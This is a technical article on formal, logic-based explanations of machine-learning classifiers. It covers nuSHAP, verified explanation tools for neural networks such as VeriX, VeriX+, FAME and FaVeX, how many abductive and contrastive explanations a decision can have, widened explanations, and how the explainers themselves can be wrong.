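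But the correction removes some information. The scores are never negative, so they can't show that a feature's value counted against the decision, as x2 = 0 does in the running example, and they don't show how much a feature changes a probability. Inputs that never occur can also affect the scores, as they do AXps.

### nuSHAP

No polynomial-time method is known for computing corrected scores exactly. The tool nuSHAP, introduced in 2025, estimates them by sampling random orders of the features. In the experiments that Létoffé and colleagues report, the settings were meant to give each estimate at least a 98.5% probability of being within 0.0015 of the true score.

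This guarantee covers only a sample of inputs, such as the training data, because nuSHAP tests sufficiency only on that sample. Testing it over the whole feature space would require running a solver for each test, and estimating one set of scores can take a very large number of tests. Marques-Silva considers this unrealistic for a highly complex model. The scores are accurate for the sample, but a feature that is irrelevant there may be relevant elsewhere.

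Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 50 decisions from each of ten tables of data and on 20 images of handwritten digits. Both tools used the inputs that SHAP had generated. The comparison measured how far their top five features overlapped, with most weight on the highest places, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages when SHAP's features are ranked by absolute score, with average times in seconds:

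| Dataset | Model | Overlap | SHAP time | nuSHAP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | logistic regression | 0.31 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral | logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris | decision tree | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 0.69 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect-4 | nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
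| clean1 | boosted trees | 0.17 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna | boosted trees | 0.43 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST digits | neural network | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools overstates the result. Two random rankings of the 57 features in the spambase data would overlap by only about 0.04 on this measure, so 0.42 is a substantial relationship. The high figure for iris is less impressive because that dataset has only four features, so random rankings would already overlap by about half. Still, the tools often disagree about which features come first, even on the adult data, where SHAP used its exact algorithm.

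The talk's slides go further and take the low overlap as proof that SHAP's results are "of very poor quality". That would follow only if nuSHAP's scores were the correct values for what SHAP measures, but the two tools measure different things. The digit images are also a doubtful test of either tool, because the sample held about 2,900 images per decision, each with 784 pixels, and a set of pixels could pass as sufficient just because few of the sampled images matched it.

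## How far do formal explanations reach into neural networks?

Neural networks are the hardest of the common models to explain formally, because an explainer has to test many features and each test can take a long time. According to *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), the first experiments, by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, used networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons to distinguish two handwritten digits. The largest network in more recent work has about 17 million parameters. Faster verification made much of this growth possible. Researchers also weakened the guarantee, which now usually covers only inputs close to the instance.

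### Why a single test can take so long

The deletion algorithm makes one oracle call per feature. In each call, a verifier (a solver built for neural networks) searches for an input that changes the class. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so one explanation takes 784 calls.

The search is hard because each rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs either its input, if that is positive, or zero. Consider a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two such units:

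```
margin = 1/2 + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2)
```

The network predicts class A if the margin is positive and class B otherwise. At the instance (0, 0), the margin is 1/2. If we fix x2 = 0, the two units always have the same output and cancel out, so the class can't change. But a verifier that bounds each unit separately can't prove this. Its bounds are at least 0 for the first unit and at most 1 for the second, so it can only show that the margin is at least −1/2, which doesn't rule out class B.

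The usual remedy is to split the problem into cases. Both units output x1 when it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the margin is 1/2 in either case. One split is enough here, but a verifier may have to split on one unit after another, and each split can double the number of cases. Twenty units allow up to about a million cases. With 230,000 units, the number of possible cases has about 69,000 digits. Good bounds let a verifier discard most cases, but on large networks it often reaches its time limit without an answer.

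### Explanations that hold only nearby

The distance-restricted explanations we met earlier only have to hold for inputs within a chosen distance ε (epsilon) of the instance. When distance means the largest change to any one feature, a set X of features is sufficient within ε if

```
for every x in the feature space with |x_i − v_i| ≤ ε for each feature i:
    (x_i = v_i for each feature i in X)  →  κ(x) = c
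```

A distance-restricted AXp is a minimal set of this kind. For images, ε is usually a share of the full brightness range, so with ε = 5%, each free pixel can become lighter or darker by up to 5% of that range.

In the small network above, ε = 1 covers the whole feature space, and the only AXp is {2}. Fixing x1 alone isn't enough, because the input (0, 1) has a margin of −1/2. If ε is 0.4, the second unit can exceed the first by at most 0.4, so the margin stays above zero and the AXp is the empty set. This explanation is correct within a distance of 0.4, but the class changes to B at (0, 0.6), which is only a little further away.

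The restriction turns the search for an explanation into a series of questions about adversarial robustness. The explainer can drop a feature exactly when no adversarial example exists within ε with the remaining features held fixed. Any robustness verifier can therefore serve as the oracle. If it finds an adversarial example, the feature stays in the explanation, and the example shows one way the decision could change.

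Small changes to an image usually leave it recognisable, so the restriction partly answers the objection about impossible inputs. But ordinary AXps for different classes can never match the same input, and the restriction loses this useful property. Suppose an image of a 3 and an image of an 8 both have no adversarial examples within ε. Each then has the empty set as its explanation, so both explanations match every image.

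Like LIME's kernel width, ε has no obviously correct value. Wu and her co-authors varied it for an image of a zero. At 1%, no pixel had to stay fixed, but more did as ε grew. The right value also depends on how the network was trained. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares two digit classifiers at ε = 5%. With ordinary training, 4% of correctly classified images had no adversarial example within this distance, compared with 52.3% after training on adversarial examples. More than half of the explanations for the second classifier would therefore have been empty.

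### VeriX: one pixel at a time

VeriX applies the deletion algorithm to these robustness questions. To order the pixels for testing, it changes each one on its own, by setting it to zero or inverting its brightness, and measures how much the network's confidence falls. It then tests the least sensitive pixels first, because they are the most likely to be unnecessary to the explanation. On the digits, with ε at 5%, explanations averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random order.

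VeriX's explanations include pixels that a person might overlook. For an image of a 2, the explanation included part of the black background as well as the white strokes, because white pixels in certain places would have turned the 2 into another digit.

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with LIME and Anchor on digits and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. VeriX's explanations were smaller but took far longer:

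- **Digits, ε = 5%:** 181 pixels in 175 seconds for VeriX, against 433 pixels in 9 seconds for LIME. Anchor's explanations averaged 495 pixels and took less than 20 seconds.
- **Traffic signs, ε = 0.5%:** 357 pixels in 14 minutes for VeriX, against 453 pixels in 8 seconds for LIME.

They didn't test SHAP. The size comparison says little about LIME, whose user chooses how many parts of the image to return.

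The VeriX paper also tested Anchor's explanations by keeping the chosen pixels and replacing the rest with parts of other images from the same dataset. After ten replacements per image, 85% of the digit explanations and 72% of the traffic-sign explanations had held every time. After a thousand, only 37% and 15% had. The results table lists VeriX at 100%, but that figure refers to its guarantee for small changes in brightness. It isn't comparable with Anchor's figures, because VeriX's proof doesn't cover changes as large as a replaced background.

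If the verifier can't determine whether a pixel can be dropped, VeriX keeps it, so a weaker verifier gives larger explanations. A verifier that only computes bounds, without splitting into cases, cut the time for a digit from 175 to 106 seconds but raised the average explanation size from 181 to 331 pixels. On the traffic signs, where ε was ten times smaller, it made the explanations only 8% larger but saved no time.

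The method also works for networks that output a number. One such network estimates how far an aircraft has strayed from the centreline of a taxiway, using a camera image of 27 by 54 pixels. An explanation guarantees that this estimate stays within a set tolerance. VeriX's explanations contained the painted lines, as expected, and sometimes an empty stretch of tarmac at the bottom middle. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network uses this area to detect whether the centreline is present.

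### VeriX+: a better order and fewer questions

VeriX+, the 2024 successor to VeriX, tests pixels in a different order. For each pixel, it computes how low the predicted class's score could fall if only that pixel varied by up to ε, and it starts with the pixels that could lower the score least. Unlike VeriX's sensitivity test, this accounts for the size of the allowed change.

VeriX+ also tests pixels in batches. For a digit, it first checks whether varying the first 392 pixels in the order together can change the class. If not, a single query removes all 392 from the explanation. Otherwise, VeriX+ halves the batch and tries again. This gives the same result as testing the pixels one by one in that order, because if varying many pixels together can't change the class, varying only some of them can't either.

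Each query about a ten-class network contains up to nine smaller queries, one for each rival class. VeriX+ starts with the class that has the second-highest score. If that class can outscore the predicted class, the other eight checks are unnecessary.

The table compares the two versions on the first 100 test images of each dataset, leaving out those with no adversarial example within ε. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and aeroplanes. Its images and those of the traffic signs have 1,024 pixels each. In a fully connected network, every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, while a convolutional network applies small filters across the image.

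| Dataset and network | ε | VeriX pixels | VeriX seconds | VeriX+ pixels | VeriX+ seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 5% | 187 | 92 | 180 | 28 |
| Digits, convolutional | 5% | 106 | 439 | 101 | 42 |
| Signs, fully connected | 1% | 529 | 615 | 334 | 150 |
| Signs, convolutional | 1% | 569 | 1,898 | 356 | 251 |
| Photographs, fully connected | 1% | 589 | 438 | 466 | 239 |
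| Photographs, convolutional | 1% | 665 | 1,617 | 554 | 371 |

The explanations barely shrank for the digits, perhaps because VeriX's were already close to the smallest possible.

For the fully connected digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the prediction was right and 399 when it was wrong. Explanation size also helped to detect images that the network was not meant to classify. Ranking one digit and one CIFAR-10 photograph by explanation size told them apart 93% of the time. For traffic signs, the figure was 98%.

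### FAME: many pixels from one set of bounds

Making each query easier also saves time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues do this by replacing the network with a simplified version whose possible outputs include all those of the original, so any proof about the simplified version also holds for the original. If the simplified version is too crude to settle a query, the method restores some of the detail and tries again. Kolárik and colleagues point out that this speeds up individual queries but that the number of features remains a bottleneck.

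*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) drops many features at once by using approximate bounds on their combined effect. Testing features separately and then dropping all those that pass isn't safe. In the running example, either x1 or x3 can vary alone without changing the class, but if both vary, the class can become 0.

For each rival class, FAME computes an upper limit on the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. The limit is the sum of a starting value and a contribution from each pixel. A negative starting value leaves a margin that the contributions must exceed before the rival could win. FAME calculates the most that each pixel could add within ε. If the total for a group of pixels is within the margin for every rival, the whole group can vary together without changing the prediction.

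In an example from Boumazouza and colleagues, there are three pixels and two rival classes, with budgets of 10 and 20:

| Pixel | Cost for rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost for rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME frees pixels in order, starting with the lowest value in the last column, so it frees pixel 3 and then pixel 1. Their values add up to 5 for the first rival and 11 for the second. Freeing pixel 2 as well would bring the first rival's total to 12, which is over budget, so pixel 2 stays fixed for now.

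If every pixel may vary at once, the bounds are loose and the budgets are too small or don't exist. FAME therefore starts by assuming that only a limited number of pixels vary. After freeing a batch, it recomputes the bounds for those pixels plus a limited number of others, which often lets it free another batch. It tests any remaining pixels individually, and it can pass the result to VeriX+ to remove unnecessary pixels that the bounds couldn't rule out.

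Boumazouza and colleagues reused four of the VeriX+ networks, with the same values of ε. The two fully connected ones have only two hidden layers of ten neurons each. These are the average sizes in pixels and times in seconds:

| Dataset and network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
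| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ in every comparison. The FAME paper also describes the method's explanations as consistently smaller, but they were larger on the fully connected traffic-sign network. VeriX+ explanations averaged 280 pixels on the fully connected digit network in the FAME paper and 180 in the VeriX+ paper, so sizes from different papers are hard to compare.

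They also tried a residual network, in which some connections skip layers, on CIFAR-10 photographs with ε = 2/255, or about 0.8%. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels in its first round, but repeated rounds raised this to 476 on average and took 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics card. The paper gives an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, although the last steps should add to the total. One of the two averages may therefore be wrong or describe a different set of images. The explanations contained about half or about three-quarters of the image, depending on which average is right.

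### FaVeX: explanations for when the verifier gives up

On larger networks, the main obstacle is often the time limit. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) tried to explain the decisions of a convolutional network with 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per query. Explaining a digit took four hours on average and left 452 pixels in the explanation. All of them remained because the verifier ran out of time, not because it had found an adversarial example.

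They propose a new kind of explanation that separates what the verifier has shown from what it couldn't settle. If a query times out, the explainer marks the feature as unknown and lets it vary in later queries. This gives the verifier more room to find adversarial examples. A small network with nine features, trained on breast cancer data, shows the difference:

| Feature | Usual method | New method |
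|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | class can't change, drop | class can't change, drop |
| 6 | class can change, keep | class can change, keep |
| 7 | time runs out, keep | time runs out, mark unknown |
| 8 | class can't change, drop | class can change, keep |
| 9 | time runs out, keep | class can change, keep |

The usual explanation is {6,7,9}, and the new one is {6,7,8,9}. Fixing the features in either set guarantees the class within ε. The new explanation has one more feature, but three of its four features have an adversarial example, compared with one of three in the usual explanation.

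Their tool, FaVeX, also speeds up the search. It tests features in batches, as VeriX+ does, but switches to one at a time once a batch has shrunk to a single feature and that feature fails, because further batches rarely succeed after that. When it looks for an adversarial example, it starts from the input that came closest to being one in the previous query and changes only the new feature. It can also reuse the case splits from that query, though this helped only on small networks. On a photograph classifier with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, with ε = 2/255, the search took an average of 468 seconds with one-by-one testing, 198 seconds with batches and 14 seconds with FaVeX. The explanations averaged 204 pixels with all three methods.

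The next table gives results for two larger convolutional networks, one with 24,600 ReLUs and the other with 230,000. "Pixels with an example" are those for which the new method found an adversarial example:

| ReLUs | Dataset | ε | Pixels in the explanation | Pixels with an example | Time | Time with the usual definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | Digits | 25% | 255 | 160 | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |
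| 24,600 | Photographs | 8/255 | 462 | 210 | 19 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 230,000 | Digits | 25% | 457 | 207 | 74 minutes | 4 hours |
| 230,000 | Photographs | 16/255 | 733 | 467 | 109 minutes | 7 hours |

With the usual definition, the verifier found no adversarial examples in any of the four settings. The averages for the larger network come from only three images per dataset.

De Palma and colleagues say that explaining one image takes on the order of an hour for networks with tens of millions of parameters. The largest network they tested has 17.2 million parameters, and its explanations took somewhat longer than an hour. They also chose networks whose training makes robustness easier to prove, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to explain.

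### Regions without a distance limit

The space explanations of Labbaf and colleagues need neither ε nor a separate query for each feature. Their tool uses the solver to prove that the instance can't have another class. It then uses Craig interpolation to extract from the proof a more general condition that the instance meets and that still guarantees the class. The resulting formula may relate several features to each other, such as age and cholesterol.

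For a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features, this took 0.04 seconds and a single query. Computing an AXp took 0.08 seconds and 13 queries, and the AXp fixed about eight of the 13 features. The drawback is that the formulas are long. They averaged 51 inequalities for the heart-attack network and, with most versions of the technique, 209 for a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons. The version that aims for the widest regions produced about 67,000 for the digit classifier.

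The original method timed out once networks had about four hidden layers. To handle deeper networks, Kolárik and colleagues fix some or all ReLUs in the activation state they have at the instance and add this requirement to the explanation. A fixed unit needs no case split. In another version, they leave a unit free if its state differs between the instance and a nearby adversarial example, since such units probably matter to the decision. In tests on image classifiers with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons, the new versions handled much deeper networks than the original, but the formulas can take up megabytes.

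They also ran VeriX with ε at 100%, so that its guarantee covered the whole feature space. In the three digits they show, VeriX allowed only a few isolated pixels to be darkened.

### Text and larger models

Text has no direct equivalent of a small change in brightness. Wu and colleagues describe a method that La Malfa and co-authors published in 2021 for classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative. It allows each word to be replaced by any of its k closest neighbours, a finite list, instead of being changed by up to ε. The guarantee covers every combination of these replacements, but not a rewritten sentence or a word outside the lists. La Malfa and co-authors also considered continuous changes to the numbers that represent each word, but thought these might be more cumbersome for language.

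None of the network methods above has produced an explanation for a large language model. Anchor can explain the decisions of Llama 3 8B, which has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest network that De Palma and colleagues explained. Language models also use operations that multiply activations together, so fixing the state of every ReLU would not make them linear. De Palma and colleagues tested only feedforward ReLU networks, and they think verification must improve before their method can be extended to other designs.

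Computing formal explanations is also mostly infeasible for modern image classifiers. Many take photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and use much larger networks.

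## Are formal explanations short enough to use, and which one should be shown?

Formal explanations for tabular data are much shorter than the sets of several hundred pixels that explain image networks, but many are still too long to keep in mind. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) computed AXps for random forests of 100 trees on 38 public datasets. The average AXp had at most five features on 14 of the datasets and more than ten on another 14. For a forest that classifies sonar signals, it had 36 of the 60 features. In *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025) list explanation size as a drawback of the logic-based approach, along with poor scalability and the need for access to the model.

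A decision can also have many AXps, and the deletion algorithm returns whichever one its feature order leads to. In the 2020 paper that proved the duality between AXps and CXps, Ignatiev and colleagues also listed every explanation of each decision for boosted-tree models on six datasets. These are the averages:

| Dataset | AXps per decision | Features per AXp | CXps per decision | Features per CXp |
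|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 9.4 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 2.4 |
| Lending Club loans | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 2.6 |
| COMPAS | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| German credit | 59.2 | 7.5 | 66.8 | 3.6 |
| Spam emails (ten words each) | 8.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 |

Listing all the explanations took between 0.1 and 17 seconds per decision on average. Someone refused credit by the German model would typically receive one AXp out of about sixty.

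### How the number of AXps can explode

Take a classifier with 2m yes-or-no features, arranged in m pairs, that gives class 1 when every pair contains at least one "yes":

```
(x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4) and ... and (x[2m−1] or x[2m])
```

Suppose every feature of the instance is "yes". The class can change only if both features of some pair change, so the CXps are the m pairs. Each AXp contains exactly one feature from each pair, so there are 2^m AXps. For m = 2, they are {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}. With 40 features, there are 20 CXps of two features each and 1,048,576 AXps of 20 features each.

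Swapping "and" with "or" in the formula turns the pairs into the AXps and gives 2^m CXps with m features each. Neither kind of explanation is always shorter or less numerous than the other.

Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that the same growth can occur with finite automata, simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. It also occurred in their experiments. On rejected strings from one test collection, the runs that reached the ten-minute limit had found about 52,000 AXps on average, from only 540 CXps.

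### Choosing by feature order

In the paired example, the deletion algorithm drops whichever feature of each pair it tests first and keeps the other. Whoever sets the testing order therefore chooses which of the million AXps the algorithm returns.

Readers can choose the order in which features are tested to leave out those that don't interest them, but a bank can also use the order to hide a feature. The feature tested first is kept only if the others don't guarantee the decision without it, so it must belong to every AXp. If a refusal has one AXp that includes the applicant's sex and another that doesn't, testing sex first always produces an explanation without it. That explanation is correct, but the applicant has no way of knowing that the other one exists.

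Asking for a smallest AXp removes some of this discretion but makes the computation harder. Some discretion remains because several AXps can tie for smallest, as all of them do in the paired example.

The features that appear in every AXp don't depend on the order. They are easy to find, since each is a CXp by itself, but they rarely form a full explanation. In the running example, x4 appears in every AXp but isn't sufficient alone, and in the paired example no feature appears in every AXp.

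Background rules can make different AXps apply to exactly the same possible inputs. In that case, Cooper and Amgoud propose showing only one of them, because people can process only so much information.

### Choosing by the user's own examples

In *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues ask the user for reference cases whose correct class they are sure of. The method then looks for a sufficient set that matches as many reference cases from the instance's class as possible and none from the other class.

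In their illustration, a classifier with four yes-or-no features, a to d, puts the input (1, 0, 0, 0) in class 1. The decision has three AXps, and the user has supplied seven reference cases:

| AXp | Matching cases the user puts in class 1 | Matching cases the user puts in class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a = 1, c = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| c = 0, d = 0 | 1 | 1 |

The method picks "a = 1 and c = 0". If the user also put (1, 0, 0, 1) in class 0, none of the three AXps would qualify, and the method would return a set of three features instead.

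This is a sensible way to get the persuasive explanations that Audemard and colleagues want, but it could hide faults from someone looking for them. The AXp "c = 0 and d = 0" is rejected because the user puts (0, 0, 0, 0) in class 0 and the classifier puts it in class 1, yet this is the AXp that would have exposed the disagreement.

Choosing which explanation to show also takes more computation. Deciding whether any explanation matches at least k reference cases is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, the same complexity class as finding a smallest AXp.

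### Showing a contrastive explanation instead

On five of the six datasets in the table, the average CXp had at most about half as many features as the average AXp. Ignatiev and colleagues note that many CXps have just one feature, and suggest that users may prefer them because they are shorter. But a CXp answers a different question from an AXp, and some of the short ones depend on impossible inputs. For the automata, CXps were longer, averaging 15 symbols compared with 11 for AXps.

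Another option is to summarize many explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for a boosted-tree model that distinguishes real handwritten digits from fakes made by a neural network. For each image, they listed 2,000 CXps, starting with the smallest, and drew a map of the pixels that appeared most often. The one-pixel CXps for a real 6 included pixels along the edge of the image. Some of the fakes had grey pixels there, which real digits seldom have, so the model had apparently learned to use this flaw to identify fakes.

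SHAP also highlighted edge pixels, but its scores didn't show that changing one of them could flip the decision. Over 100 images, about 40% of SHAP's top pixels also appeared in the 100 smallest CXps. Since those CXps involved only about 60 of the 784 pixels, about 8% of randomly chosen pixels would have appeared in them.

### Conditions wider than a single value

An AXp fixes each of its features at one exact value, so it is narrow when the features are numeric. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* gives the example of a classifier that predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kg. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, the AXp is "age = 65 and weight = 85", which guarantees nothing about a patient aged 66.

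An inflated explanation replaces each value with a range or a list of values that still guarantees the decision. For this patient, it can be "age 60 to 80 and weight 80 to 150". If the classifier accepts ages from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150, these conditions cover a third of the ages and 70% of the weights, and so about 23% of the feature space.

To compute one, the explainer starts from an AXp and widens one feature at a time, checking after each step that the guarantee still holds. The 2023 paper works through a grading formula in which every mark is out of 10:

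```
score = max(0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, project)
```

A score from 7 up to, but not including, 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project scores 8. One AXp is "quiz = 5 and project = 8". The explainer widens it in steps of 0.2:

1. With full marks for exam and homework, the formula's first part is 0.3 × quiz + 7. A quiz mark of 6.6 gives 8.98, still a B, but 6.8 gives 9.04, which is an A. The upper limit is therefore 6.6.
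2. The quiz mark can fall to 0, because the project alone keeps the score at 8.
3. The project mark can rise to 8.8 and fall to 7.

The result is "quiz at most 6.6 and project between 7 and 8.8".

For a feature without an order, such as the colour of a car, the explainer tries adding each of the other values in turn. For a numeric feature in a tree model, it needs no step size, because the model treats all values between two neighbouring thresholds the same way. A yes-or-no feature can't be widened, because allowing both values would amount to dropping the feature, and none of the features in an AXp can be dropped.

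Izza and colleagues could widen conditions for the 38 random forests on all but three datasets. The average time per decision was 7 seconds overall. It was under half a second on half of the datasets but reached 144 seconds on one set of breast cancer data. Widening added an average of 7 values on the income data and 1.7 on the Lending Club data, but hundreds on many datasets with numeric measurements.

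CXps benefit from narrowing the range of values instead. For the 65-year-old patient, age is a CXp, but most readers would want to know which ages change the prediction. The narrowed CXp is "age below 60".

### The most general explanation

The order of widening matters, as the order of deletion does. Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 4 on income and on savings, and approves anyone whose scores add up to at least 4. An applicant scores 3 on both. Widening income first gives "income at least 1 and savings at least 3", which covers 3/16 of the feature space. But "income at least 2 and savings at least 2" also guarantees approval and covers 4/16.

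No other pair of ranges does better, although the bank approves half of the feature space. Separate ranges can't express that high savings make up for a low income. Labbaf and colleagues criticised AXps for the same limitation.

The 2025 paper's method for finding the ranges with the largest coverage is much like the search for a smallest AXp. One solver computes the largest region around the instance that contains none of the counterexamples found so far, starting with the whole feature space. A second solver searches that region for an input that the classifier assigns to a different class. If it finds one, later regions must exclude that input. If there is none, the region is the answer, because every larger region contains a known counterexample.

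Izza and colleagues tested 25 decisions on each of 12 numeric datasets. The table gives average coverage of the feature space and average times for some of their random forests:

| Dataset | Coverage, inflated | Coverage, most general | Time, inflated | Time, most general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 0.4% | 4.2% | 0.15 s | 13 s |
| Thyroid disease | 2.6% | 8.9% | 0.41 s | 2 s |
| Appendicitis | 5.3% | 18.4% | 0.16 s | 97 s |
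| Banknotes | 11.8% | 24.1% | 0.12 s | 21 s |
| Wine | 1.5% | 3.5% | 0.27 s | 196 s |
| Iris flowers | 9.7% | 9.9% | 0.20 s | 0.6 s |

Average coverage at least doubled on six of the 12 datasets. With boosted trees, coverage on the thyroid data rose from 1.3% to 17.8%. The explanations stayed about as short as before, except on the wine data, where they shrank from 11 features to four. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi finished every case within the 15-minute limit, while a MaxSAT solver given essentially the same problem timed out on some.

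These percentages treat all values in a feature's range as equally likely, so a large region may contain few real people. Izza and colleagues also define a version that measures each range by its share of the training data. But it multiplies the shares of separate features, so it still gives weight to combinations of values that never occur.

### Do people understand the model better?

There is little evidence from human participants, and most of it concerns the heuristic tools. In the 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the model before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. In their later study, students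 predicted a model's decisions more accurately after seeing one anchor than after seeing one LIME explanation.

Neither experiment included AXps or CXps. The papers on inflated and most general explanations measure length, coverage and time, and Cuartas Granada and colleagues state that their experiments test performance, not whether the explanations are meaningful to humans. An AXp has the same rule format as an anchor, so people could probably apply it as accurately as an anchor when it fits a new case. But a rule that fixes nine features will seldom fit a new case, so readers would often have to answer "I don't know".

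### The case for a short, approximate rule

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can understand an explanation with hundreds of features, however faithful it is. LIME therefore limits the number of parts it shows, and Anchor allows a few exceptions so that its rule applies to more cases.

*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) supports this argument with figures. For random forests on the income data, Anchor's rules averaged three conditions and had a coverage of 36%. Sufficient explanations from the formal tool PyXAI averaged 19 conditions and had a coverage of 3%. (The count can include several conditions on one feature.) Anchor's coverage was also higher on four of the other five datasets with results for both tools. On the fifth, which contains data on autism, PyXAI had the higher coverage, 11% against 8%, but its explanations were over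 four times as long as Anchor's.

A three-condition rule with rare exceptions is the better choice for someone who wants to predict what the model will usually do, but a poor choice for an applicant who might be one of the exceptions. An explainer with access to the model could serve both people by showing the rule along with a counterexample from the solver.

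## Can a formal explainer itself be wrong?

By definition, the features in an AXp force the class. But the features a program returns may not, if the program has a bug or its formula describes a slightly different classifier from the one in use. Marques-Silva writes that trustworthy AI needs rigorous definitions, rigorous computation and certification of the computed results, and adds in the 2026 talk that the guarantees only matter if people can check the explainers for bugs.

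### Where errors can enter

A solver reasons about a copy of the classifier, written as constraints, and the copy can differ from the original in small ways. For example, the SAT encoding of a random forest counts one vote per tree. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, each tree instead gives a probability for every class, and the forest picks the class with the highest average. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, print both versions of a three-tree forest that identifies species of iris. They can disagree about a flower with sepals 5 cm long and 3 cm wide and petals 4 cm long and 1.8 cm wide:

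| Tree | Vote | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Setosa | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Versicolor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Virginica | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Total | one each | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The probabilities favour Versicolor, but the votes are tied, and Izza and colleagues' rule gives ties to the class listed first, Setosa. An explainer that used the wrong version would visibly predict the wrong species for this flower. If the two versions agreed on a flower, nobody would notice the mistake, but the explanation could still fail for other inputs.

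An explainer that models a forest's voting method correctly can still be wrong if it breaks ties differently from the forest. Suppose a forest has two trees, one that votes x1 and one that votes x2, and ties go to class 0. The instance (1, 1) is in class 1, and its only AXp is {1,2}. An explainer that gives ties to class 1 would drop feature 1 and return {2}, which isn't sufficient because (0, 1) is in class 0. The opposite mistake, giving ties to class 0 when they really go to class 1, is less harmful because the explainer returns {1,2}, which is still sufficient, though either feature alone would do.

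These mistakes are easy to make. For a two-class forest of n trees that predicts class 1, Izza and colleagues write that the prediction changes to class 0 once class 0 has n/2 votes, rounded down. This is right for 50 trees, where 25 votes make a tie and class 0 wins ties. For 51 trees the formula also gives 25, but class 0 needs 26 votes to win. An explainer built on this formula would accept false counterexamples and keep features it could have dropped. The error may be only in the paper's text and not in the code.

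Arithmetic is another source of error. An SMT solver can calculate with exact real numbers, whereas the model rounds each result to a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3. If one class gets 0.1 and 0.2 from two trees and another gets 0.3 from one, the scores are tied in exact arithmetic but not in the running model. Such near-ties are probably rare in boosted trees. An explainer can guard against them by counting an input as a counterexample whenever another class's score comes within a small tolerance of the predicted class's score, but it may then keep an unnecessary feature.

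A formal explainer can be wrong when the model's format changes. XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, adds a starting value to the trees' total. In a two-class model, this value is the log-odds of a number called the base score. A base score of 0.2 gives a starting value of about −1.39, so an input whose trees add up to 1 has a total of −0.39 and gets the negative class. An explainer that missed the base score would put this input in the positive class. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, newer versions of XGBoost store the base score differently, and PyXAI, a library of formal explainers, gave incorrect predictions and explanations with XGBoost versions after 1.7.3. PyXAI's developers fixed this in release 2.0.0.

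The algorithm can also contain errors. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) examines a method that simplifies a tree's formula to decide whether two trees always agree. People have also used this method for explanations. Some implementations of the simplification step can cause the method to give wrong answers about whether the trees agree.

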